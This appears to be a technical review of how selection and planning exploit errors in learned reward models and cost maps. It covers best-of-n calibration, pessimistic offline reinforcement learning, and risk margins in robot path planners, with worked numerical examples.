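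Softening can still help, because it keeps the system from concentrating on very rare answers with the highest scores. Suppose 20% of answers are worth 0.9, nearly all the rest are worth 0.5, and both kinds are scored accurately. One answer in 10,000 is faulty, worth 0 but scored 1. With unlimited candidates, best-of-n always returns a faulty answer, while soft best-of-n has an average true value of 0.76 at κ = 5, 0.90 at κ = 20 and 0.07 at κ = 100. Without the faulty answers, best-of-n would reach 0.9, and soft best-of-n could not do better at any κ.

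Aminian and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. They used a 1-billion-parameter language model and had another model judge quality. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and softening reduced the decline.

The best κ also depends on the kind of error. Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection on their simulated robot with 75 candidate movements per choice. When the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, κ = 16 (in units of the typical spread of scores) raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%. When it responded too strongly, κ = 8 raised the share from 47.8% to 52.2%. When the predicted object positions were noisy, κ = 2 worked best, but it raised the share by only 1.3 percentage points.

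### Will the chosen setting transfer?

In the example with 20 answers, the result depends on a single label. If the top answer were right, accuracy would rise with every extra draft, and the best n would be as large as possible. Larger calibration sets have the same weakness at higher n. With 1,000 drafts, half of the winners come from the top 0.07% of the base policy's answers, which is about 7 answers in a calibration set of 10,000.

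Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of labelled answers can rule out a later fall at values of n larger than the pool. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, a pool of 1,000 would probably contain no example of it, yet the fault could determine which draft is chosen in most searches over 10,000 drafts.

The best n also differs between prompts, and an average can hide this. Suppose half of the prompts behave like the example, with an accuracy of 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. For the other half, only 1% of answers are right, but they always score highest, so accuracy is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Average accuracy is 40% at n = 4, 23% at n = 40 and 50% at n = 500. Of these three values, n = 500 gives the highest average, but the system is then almost always wrong on the first half of the prompts. Using n = 4 for the first half and n = 500 for the second would raise average accuracy to 87%.

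Khattar and colleagues found a similar contrast in robot tasks. Averaged over 60 task cases and three kinds of verifier error, the rate of safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. On a soda-handover task with noisy object positions, it fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect strongly, and each of its figures comes from only ten episodes. In a small experiment with film reviews, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) also found that best-of-n became less reliable on hard prompts as n grew.

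Choosing n, the number of drafts, separately for each prompt would help only if the choice reflected true value. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) adapts n to each prompt using proxy scores and the computation each draft takes. This can save computation, but it can't detect when a high proxy score is wrong.

A new base policy can also move the threshold, since percentiles are relative to its answers. If the faulty top group in the example grew from 5% to 10% of answers, the best n would drop from 4 to 3. If it shrank to 0.5%, the best n would rise to 7. The format of the reward model's input can also matter. Gui and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reward model score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When its input included the question, accuracy peaked at 64 drafts with no clear decline afterwards. When it received only the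 answers, accuracy peaked at 4 drafts and was 6 points lower at 256.

Calibration of other settings can transfer poorly too. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights on the verifier's safety and progress scores, using an approach from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). For each error in the simulated arm's response, they fitted the weights on three task cases and tested them on the other 57. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell and violations rose.

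### Calibrating at deployment strength

A designer can avoid much of this extrapolation by running the search at its intended strength and labelling the winners. For example, the system could generate 1,000 drafts for each of 200 prompts, and people could label the winner among the first 10, the first 100 and all 1,000. That takes at most 600 labels, instead of the 200,000 needed to label every draft, and estimates accuracy at each number of drafts with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. This test would still have a 13% chance of missing a failure that affects one winner in 100.

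The n with the best measured accuracy may owe part of its lead to noise, so the designer should check the choice on unused prompts, as Hu and Tang did with unused test items. Gui and colleagues ran such a test with 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. On half of the data, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were right less often than average. If so, they chose a limit on n, and otherwise they kept n = 32. On the other half, this raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six where the top answers were worse than average. All six involved programming. For three of those reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, a single answer was best.

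### Tuning the search or tuning a penalty

In the same test, soft selection with a tuned κ gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six programming cases, about as well as a limit on n did. The better method depends on where the errors are. In the worked example, best-of-4 is right 75% of the time. With unlimited drafts and percentiles as scores, a KL penalty reaches 70% at its best coefficient, and the chi-squared penalty behind InferenceTimePessimism reaches 82%. A quantilizer that draws from the top half reaches 90%, because all the right answers here are equally good.

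None of these methods changes how the answers rank, so they all keep the faulty answer at the top. Penalising answers for uncertainty can lower the faulty answer's rank. On school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues got higher accuracy with such a penalty than with best-of-n, with each method at its best n. This depends on the uncertainty estimate being higher for faulty answers.

A limit on n saves computation, since a system that needs only 4 drafts doesn't have to generate 1,000. But the limit stops protecting the system if someone raises it when computation gets cheaper. A fixed κ or chi-squared coefficient largely avoids this problem. In either case, the designer needs to recalibrate when the reward model, the base policy or the mix of prompts changes. More preference data may also justify a higher limit, as the divergence budget of Aouad and colleagues suggests.

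## Should the margin grow with the planning horizon?

Designers can calibrate a limit on the number of drafts because people or tests can judge the finished answers. Calibration is harder for a system that plans a sequence of actions, because a longer horizon also changes the score and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Much of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as hospital records or human driving, without trying out any actions itself.

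### Why a fixed log favours overrated actions

Many of these agents learn a value function, Q, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Training repeatedly moves Q towards this target:

target = reward + γ × Q(next state, the policy's action there)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

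Each training target uses the reward and next state from the log, but the policy chooses the next action, which may never appear in the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training pushes the policy towards actions with a high Q, including unfamiliar ones whose Q is too high. An agent that could act would try such an action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction, and the training targets spread the error to earlier states.

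The problem exists even at a horizon of one step. Suppose the log contains 100 tries of an action worth 0.5 and one try each of 20 actions worth 0. If the noise in a single reward has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the action with the highest average reward means choosing a worthless one 99.9% of the time. Deducting three standard errors from each average reduces this to about 1%.

### Pessimistic value iteration

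Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this deduction to tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates every action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty, and limits the result to between zero and the largest total reward still available. It then picks the action with the highest result and uses that result in the estimates for the step before.

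Suppose every penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate it applies to. The chosen policy then earns at least its estimated value. The best policy's estimate can fall short of its true value by the penalty plus the error at each step, which is at most twice the penalty. Since the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimate,

loss ≤ 2 × the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path

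The log therefore has to cover good behaviour well, but gaps in its coverage of bad behaviour do no harm.

For problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features, the penalty is an uncertainty estimate multiplied by

β = c × d × H × √log(2dHK/ξ)

Here K is the number of recorded episodes, ξ is the allowed probability of failure and c is a constant. The coefficient grows slightly faster than the horizon. The factor H appears because the next state can be worth anything from 0 to H, so the possible error in estimating its value grows with H. These larger penalties add up over more steps. With good coverage, the bound on the loss is proportional to H²/√K, apart from the logarithm. Doubling the horizon quadruples this bound but only doubles the largest possible reward. Keeping the bound at the same share of that reward therefore takes about four times as many recorded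 episodes.

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a similar penalty for problems with S states, A actions and H steps: C × H × log(HSA/δ)/√n, where C is a constant, δ is the allowed probability of failure and n is the number of times an action appears in the logged data. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, going from 10 to 20 steps doubles H but raises the logarithm by only 5%. The logarithm grows slowly because the penalty has to cover each one-step estimate rather than each possible policy, and the number of policies grows far faster.

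### Penalties on a learned model of the world

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) trains an agent inside a learned model that predicts the next state and reward. It replaces each reward r with r − λu, where u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. One way to measure the error is total variation distance, roughly the probability that the model predicts the wrong next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, a wrong state can reduce the agent's total future reward by at most 1/(1 − γ), and the theory sets λ = γ/(1 − γ).

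With this λ, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return. The price is a deduction that grows quickly with the horizon. If u is 0.001 at every step, the deductions are:

| Effective horizon | λ | Deduction per step | Total deduction | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99 | 0.099 | 9.9 | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.999 | 999 | 99.9% |

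At the longest horizon, an error of one in a thousand removes nearly all of the return, because the argument assumes that any mistake could ruin the rest of the episode. Yu, Thomas and colleagues also give a version for tasks in which similar states have similar values. In that version, λ depends on how quickly value changes from one state to the next, and it need not grow with the horizon. For example, a robot that drifts a centimetre off its path and steers back loses little, however long the episode is. Yu, Thomas and colleagues prefer the first version because the assumption behind the second is generally impossible to verify.

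In practice they tune λ, because their uncertainty estimate (the largest standard deviation predicted by an ensemble of models) may be too high or too low. They tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The penalised method averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the same kind of training without a penalty, and scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets.

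With the penalty, the agent could still learn behaviour that was not in its training data. Trained on a log of a robot running, it learned to jump while running and earned a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. These experiments show that a penalty can help, but they do not test whether λ should grow with the horizon.

Even with a fixed coefficient, the total deduction grows with the length of the plan. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scores a candidate action by predicting several steps ahead and subtracting a constant times the uncertainty at each predicted step. With an average uncertainty of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the deduction is 0.5 for 5 steps and 5 for 50 steps. MOPO's penalty is still used on real robots, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning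 Work* (2025).

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Kumar and colleagues need neither a model of the world nor an estimate of uncertainty. Their method, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the usual training objective:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Minimising this term lowers the value of actions that the policy often chooses but the log rarely contains, and raises the value of recorded ones. At each state, the deduction from the policy's value is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the behaviour that produced the log. Suppose the log contains action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. The deduction is 1.8α for a policy that chooses each half the time and 9α for one that always chooses B. Deductions accumulate over later states, just as rewards do.

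Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value stays below the true value if α is large enough. The required α grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) and shrinks as the log grows. It also shrinks as the policy moves further from recorded behaviour, because the deduction already grows with that distance. Their formula is based on how often each state appears in the log, not how often each action does, so it understates the error for rare actions. But even if the error grows with the square root of the average density ratio, as in the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the chi-squared deduction eventually exceeds it. The coefficient therefore needs to grow with the horizon here, but not with the strength of selection.

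Like other divergence penalties, this one treats all rare actions alike, whereas MOPO can allow an unfamiliar action if the model's uncertainty about it is low.

Another approach estimates a new policy's return by reweighting recorded episodes according to how much more likely each would be under that policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that the weights for successive steps multiply, so the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take the recorded action at each of 100 steps, the whole episode is weighted by a factor of about 13,800.

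### Looking less far ahead

A designer can shorten the horizon instead of enlarging the penalty. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning with a smaller discount factor γ than the task's own can produce a better policy when the planner has estimated its model from data. If the model is exact, shortening the horizon cannot improve the plan.

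Their explanation resembles the reason for preferring a simple statistical model when data are scarce. At γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the model's predictions of where actions lead can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could look best, depending on what the model predicts, so noise in the data can more easily lead the planner to choose a bad one. A short horizon introduces bias, because the planner neglects later rewards, but it reduces the variance caused by this noise.

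A rough bound shows the trade-off. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task has an effective horizon of 100. A planner with a shorter effective horizon T can lose up to 100 − T by neglecting later rewards. By the error argument behind MOPO, model error can add a loss of up to 2u × T × (T − 1). The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

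| Planner's horizon (T) | Neglected rewards | Bound on loss, u = 0.005 | Bound on loss, u = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| 25 | 75 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 74.5 | 54.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 19.8 |

Of the four horizons, 50 gives the lowest bound with the less accurate model, and the full 100 gives the lowest with the more accurate one. Real losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. The loss from planning only a few steps ahead also depends on the task, as *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* shows for planners with accurate models. It is small if good immediate choices usually lead to good states.

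### Deeper search in games

Researchers studying two-player games had found decades earlier that looking further ahead can produce worse decisions. A game program typically explores moves to a fixed depth, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each player picks the move that scores best for them. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper this way makes decisions increasingly random. Nau also proved the effect for a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search.

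A simple calculation shows how errors can build up as a search looks further ahead. Suppose every position offers two moves, and a player wins if at least one of them leads to a position the opponent loses. The player to move wins 61.8% of positions, the share that stays the same at every depth when positions are independent. Suppose also that the evaluation is wrong about 10% of positions, independently and at every depth. Searching two moves ahead raises the error rate from 10% to 14%, four moves to 19%, six moves to 25% and ten moves to 39%, which is slightly worse than always predicting a win for the player to move.

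When the program picks the best-scoring move for each player, it tends to pick positions it has overrated for that player. To recognise a lost position, it has to correctly judge both of the positions that can follow, so the risk of error nearly doubles at that point. As with drafts, subtracting the same amount from every score would not change which move the program picks.

Zuckerman et al. note, however, that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. One likely reason is that positions a few moves apart in chess tend to have similar values, whereas the calculation treats them as independent. Evaluations can also become more accurate near the end of a game. The problem can also arise without an opponent, and *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games.

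### Overestimation caused by stopping too soon

MOPO and similar methods train the agent on short simulated episodes, called rollouts, that start from recorded states. Keeping rollouts short limits how far model errors can build up, but Sims, Lu and colleagues found that stopping them early creates a different error (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

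Suppose the log covers positions 0 to 10 on a line, the agent can move one position at a time, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout can reach position 13 only on its last step, so no rollout includes an action taken from there. The target for position 12 still uses the estimated value of position 13, and no data corrects that estimate. If it starts too high, the agent learns to head for position 13. Because a neural network generalises between similar states, raising the estimate for position 12 can also raise the estimate for position 13, and both can keep increasing.

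Sims and colleagues removed model error by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the uncertainty penalties in MOPO and related methods disappear. The score of a leading method fell by at least 84% on five of nine datasets, though it should have improved if model error were the only problem. On one walking-robot dataset, it dropped from 87.7 to 7.2. In a small test environment that also used the true dynamics, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem.

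They also tested the standard method with a learned model but no penalty. Its value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have explained them, yet the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10. The overestimation therefore came from the value function, not from exaggerated rewards in the model. Uncertainty penalties had probably reduced it by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain far from the logged data, where untrained states are also more common.

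Sims and colleagues move the margin to where the error arises by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate in each target. With the true dynamics, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. They acknowledge that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, so a task with larger model errors may need both kinds of penalty.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

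*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) drops the uncertainty penalty and lengthens the rollouts. Its agent maximises average return over 100 learned models, which approximate a Bayesian posterior over how the world works. The agent also remembers the episode so far, so it can adapt as it learns how the real environment behaves.

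Ni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two slot-machine arms. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always pulls that arm. An agent without a penalty tries the second arm briefly and keeps whichever pays better. Suppose the test takes ten pulls out of 100. On average, the agent without a penalty gets three fewer payouts than the other agent if the second arm pays 20% of the time, and 30 more if it pays 80% of the time. This advantage depends on the agent being able to recover from a bad try. They suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

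In longer tasks, removing the penalty also removes a check on overestimated values. Ni and colleagues replace it with the rollout itself. After H imagined steps, the target for the first action is

sum of the H predicted rewards, each discounted + γᴴ × Q at the final step

The learned value Q gets less weight as H grows. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Q is 50 points too high at the end of every rollout. The next table adds two kinds of reward error to this. In the first case, every predicted reward is 0.05 too high. In the second, the first predicted reward is exact and the error grows by 0.005 with each further step.

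| Rollout length (H) | Excess from Q | Total excess, constant reward error | Total excess, growing reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 26.3 | 28.7 | 32.9 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 48.0 |

Long rollouts greatly reduce the excess if the model stays accurate, but when its errors grow, the medium length is best of the three.

Ni and colleagues therefore stop each rollout when the models disagree too much. They measure disagreement on every recorded state and action, and set the threshold at a chosen quantile of those measurements. By default, a rollout stops only when disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recorded data. They also normalise the features inside each model, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. In one test without normalisation, predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps.

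With the default threshold, rollouts commonly lasted 64 to 512 steps. Stopping them sooner made the results much worse. On 12 datasets of walking and hopping robots, the average score was 80.1 with the default threshold, 69.6 with the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, 45.1 at the 99th and 22.5 at the 90th. The failures came with severe overestimation of value, which supports the explanation that short rollouts rely too heavily on Q.

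Their full comparison covers 33 datasets. Penalised methods still had higher averages on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Datasets | Ni and colleagues | Best penalised method with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and hopping robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and hopping robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

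The unpenalised method set a new best average on each of seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and little variety. As is common in this field, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using performance in the true environment, which a designer with only a log could not do.

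Adding a penalty to the paper's own method had mixed effects. A small penalty barely changed the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one hopping dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the mazes every penalty tested lowered performance. The experiments did not vary the penalty and the rollout length together, so they don't show whether the best penalty coefficient rises with the horizon when the rest of the method stays fixed.

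### What a longer horizon changes

The evidence for shorter horizons conflicts less with the evidence for longer ones than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues shorten the horizon by lowering γ, which gives distant rewards less weight. Cutting a rollout from 500 steps to 5 leaves γ unchanged and uses a learned value function to estimate the later rewards. Ni and colleagues themselves recommend lowering γ when value estimates look too high.

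Accumulated model error most strongly justifies a larger margin when one mistake can ruin every later step. In that case, the coefficient on each step's uncertainty may have to grow with the horizon, as it does in the theory behind MOPO. If the system can correct its mistakes, a fixed coefficient may be enough, because the deductions for uncertainty already add up over the plan's steps.

A longer rollout can justify a smaller margin for errors in the learned terminal value, because that value is discounted more heavily. In the example with γ = 0.99, deducting 50 points from Q would lower the target by 47.5 points after 5 steps but by only 0.3 after 512.

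A longer horizon also multiplies the number of possible plans. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at each step, all its plans are equally good, and each step's predicted reward has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected overstatement for the plan with the highest predicted reward is then at most 10.7 points for 5 steps and 21.5 for 10. Both limits are about 2.1 points per step, so a constant deduction per step grows as fast as the limit. If the same error instead repeats at every step of a plan, as when a model always underestimates friction, the limit rises from 4.8 to 6.8 points per step, and a constant deduction can become too small.

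## How do robot planners exploit errors in their cost maps, and what margins do they use?

A robot crossing rough ground usually plans its route on a cost map, a grid in which each cell holds an estimate of how difficult or dangerous that spot is. The planner picks the path with the lowest total cost. Some systems learn the costs from driving data and others calculate them from laser measurements with hand-written rules, but both kinds of map contain errors.

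Suppose every cell in a small field truly costs 5, and the robot has to cross it from left to right. The estimates in each column are right on average:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Lane B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Lane C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If the robot has to stay in its lane, it compares three paths and picks lane B, whose estimated cost of 19 is 1 below the true cost of 20. If it can also move to a neighbouring lane at each step, it has 41 paths to choose from. The path with the lowest estimated cost runs through A, B, C and B, and its estimate of 15 is 5 too low. This is the optimizer's curse in a planner that minimizes costs instead of maximizing scores.

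All paths are equally good here, so the errors only make the forecast wrong. They do damage when the map hides a hazard. Suppose one cell in 1,000 is a hazard that the map marks as the easiest ground. A random path of 20 cells crosses a hazard 2% of the time. A planner that picks the lowest-cost of three cells at each step crosses one 6% of the time, and a planner that picks from ten does so 18% of the time.

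### The mean of the worst outcomes

Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, describe a planner that they used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves. The planner treats the cost of each cell as uncertain, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Sparse laser measurements and doubt about the robot's own position both make σ larger. The planner then replaces the mean with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst 1 − α share of cases. For a normal distribution this is

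cell cost = μ + σ × φ(z)/(1 − α)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α, and φ is the normal density. The multiplier on σ is 0.20 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 2.06 at α = 0.95. The formula is therefore a confidence bound whose penalty coefficient the designer sets through α.

Suppose the robot can cross one cell of rubble (mean cost 2, standard deviation 1) or go around it over two flat cells (mean cost 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1 each). At α = 0.1 the rubble costs 2.20 and the detour 3.04, so the robot crosses the rubble. At α = 0.95 the rubble costs 4.06 and the detour 3.41, so it takes the detour.

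STEP adds up these costs along the path, so the total margin grows with the path's length even at a fixed α. If the errors are independent and normal, the upper bound on the expected underestimate also grows in proportion to the number of steps. When the robot can move to any of eight neighbouring cells and never revisits one, that bound is 2.04 standard deviations per step, slightly less than the 2.06 that STEP adds at α = 0.95. Errors that repeat along the path, such as the same large underestimate for every patch of mud, can still exceed this margin.

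The designer sets α based on the robot's mission, not the number of paths the planner compares. The planner also treats cells above a maximum risk as obstacles. If the robot gets trapped, the planner gradually lowers α until it finds a way out, so the margin shrinks when no acceptable path exists.

Dixit and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps, in which higher values of α produced longer detours over safer ground. They also ran the system on wheeled and four-legged robots in a lava tube, a mine, an abandoned subway and the competition's final course. They report that the robots found safe paths through narrow corridors, warehouse clutter and loose rock, but their evidence is example maps and routes, which don't show how much the risk margin contributed.

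*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. The model learns a distribution of traction for each kind of terrain, because two patches of vegetation can look the same but give different traction. The planner predicts the robot's movement using the average of the worst α share of traction values. Lowering α makes this planner more cautious, the opposite of its effect in STEP.

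Suppose a patch of bushes has a traction of 0.9 in 80% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, and the robot commands a speed of 1 metre per second. With the mean traction of 0.74, the expected time to cross 10 metres is 13.5 seconds. With α = 0.5, the traction drops to 0.58 and the expected time rises to 17.2 seconds, so a 15-second detour over clear ground becomes the better choice.

In simulation, more caution helped only up to a point. With a very low α, the predicted movements became so short that the planner could no longer find a route to the goal, and the robot got stuck more often. A small racing car did best at α = 0.8, finishing all five races in the fastest times. In six outdoor trials, a four-legged Spot robot did best at α = 0.9. The planners compared 1,024 candidate movements on the car and 800 on Spot. Because the robots and terrain also differed, these results don't show whether the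 best α depends on the number of candidates.

### Unfamiliar ground

A traction distribution is reliable only for terrain like that in the training data. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate how common each cell's features were in training and convert this density to a confidence score:

confidence = (density − lowest training density)/(highest training density − lowest training density)

If a cell's score falls below a threshold, the planner adds a large penalty or assumes zero traction there. A threshold of 0 flags only terrain more unusual than anything in the training data. The designer picks the threshold before deployment, and it does not depend on the amount of search.

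Cai and colleagues tested this in a simulation built from recordings of two forests, one for training and one for testing. Raising the threshold improved the success rate by up to 30%, to nearly 100% at a threshold of 0.75, but slowed the trips. Penalties worked about as well as zero traction for reaching the goal, and got the robot there faster. In the outdoor test, Spot had trained on five minutes of walking and then met much taller vegetation. It got stuck without the penalty and people had to steer it out, but it needed no help when the penalty was used.

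### Planning for many possible rewards

A map can also be wrong because its designer never thought of some kind of terrain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

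probability of the written reward ∝ exp(b × true reward that a robot following it would earn in training)

b measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over possible true rewards. On training maps that contain only grass and dirt, a reward that heavily penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot has to treat both as plausible.

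The robot samples plausible rewards and picks the path whose lowest total across the samples is highest. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the total and the sampled rewards for a lava cell are −10, 0 and 10. A four-step path through one lava cell has a lowest total of −14, while an eight-step detour around the lava has −8, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that took the written reward literally, with 0 for lava, would cross the lava.

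If the true reward is in the sample, a path's lowest total under the sampled rewards can't exceed its true total, however many paths the planner compares. The size of the margin depends on how many rewards the designer samples. If a path's possible totals are normally distributed, the lowest of 10 samples averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 averages 3.24 below. The guarantee fails if none of the rewards under consideration resembles the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is likely when terrain is described by raw colour values and rewards have to be linear.

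The sampled rewards may also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose one gives −10 for lava and 0 for ice, and another gives 0 for lava and −10 for ice. A path that crosses one cell of each has a worst total of −10, because neither reward penalises both. Taking the worst reward separately at each step gives −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this more cautious version substantially more robust.

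Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward's zero point is. Suppose action A beats action B by 2 points under one reward and loses by 1 under the other. If B scores zero under both rewards, A's worst score is −1, so the robot picks B. If A scores zero under both, B's worst score is −2, so the robot picks A. In the paper's preliminary tests, setting the zero at the average result in the training environment worked best.

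On simulated test maps with 5% lava, these robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They also failed less often when one of two sensors mistook lava for the goal. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava. The literal robots went wrong because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the goal. The robots using the new method did worse because they had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that robots using the new method also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, and suggest that they ask the designer about them.

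### Raising costs after a mistake

CMAX, the method in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020), raises costs only after the robot discovers an error. It compares the result of each action with the model's prediction. If the two differ, it leaves the model unchanged and raises the cost of that action in that state to the total number of states. Ordinary actions cost at most 1, so on a grid of 10,000 cells the new cost is 10,000, more than any detour that never revisits a cell. The planner will therefore use that action again only if it finds no other route.

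The penalty depends on the size of the map but not on how many states the planner examines before each move. Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal if there is always a route free of actions already known to be faulty. On the same grid, the proven limit for reaching the goal is 100 million moves with a shallow search. The limit falls to 510,000 if the planner can examine every state before each move and the model is wrong about 50 actions. More search helps here because each error can mislead the planner only until the robot runs into it.

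In simulation, a gripper had to push a box around obstacles that were missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 15% to 50% for three methods that learned from experience. A real robot arm tried to lift a dumbbell over an obstacle, using a model that treated the dumbbell as light. The arm could not raise it high enough, so it carried the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead. This took 36 moves, compared with 26 for a light block.

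CMAX did worse where errors were common. On a grid with 80% unmodelled ice, it needed about 2,870 moves. A method that corrected its model needed about 2,190, and one that ignored the model needed about 1,000. CMAX also can't help if the first mistake destroys the robot.

### Margins that grow with the size of the plan

Two control methods require more caution or more evidence as the plan gets larger. Chance-constrained planning limits the probability η that a plan breaks a constraint at any step, for instance by hitting an obstacle. As Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, explain, many planners split this risk budget over the steps. By the union bound, a plan of T steps stays within the budget if the risk at each step is at most η/T. If the robot's position error is normal with standard deviation σ, it must then keep a distance from obstacles of

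clearance = σ × z(1 − η/T)

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

In the scenario approach, developed by Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi, the planner draws random scenarios, such as possible movements of an obstacle, and finds the best plan that is safe in all of them. This does not assume a particular error distribution. The plan could still fail in a new scenario, and this is more likely when the planner has many decision variables.

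In a convex problem, where any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, at most d scenarios hold the best plan in place, where d is the number of decision variables. Removing any other scenario leaves the plan unchanged. Now suppose the designer draws N + 1 scenarios and sets one aside at random. The plan fitted to the rest can fail on that one only if it is among the d that matter, so the average risk of failure is at most d/(N + 1). A later refinement also limits the chance δ that an unlucky sample leads to a plan with a risk above η. It is enough that

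N ≥ (2/η) × (d + log(1/δ))

Suppose a robot has a position error of 10 centimetres, a risk limit of 5% and two control values to choose at each step, and δ is 1%:

| Steps in the plan | Risk allowed per step | Clearance | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 cm | 265 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 26 cm | 985 |
| 30 | 0.17% | 29 cm | 2,585 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 33 cm | 8,185 |

The clearance only doubles between 1 and 100 steps, while the number of scenarios grows about thirtyfold. Neither formula contains the number of plans the planner compares. In chance-constrained planning, the planner calculates each plan's risk from an assumed error distribution, and comparing more plans doesn't change that calculation. But if the distribution is wrong, a harder search can find plans whose calculated risk is too low. The scenario formula already covers the best of all possible plans, so it uses d instead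 of the number of plans compared.

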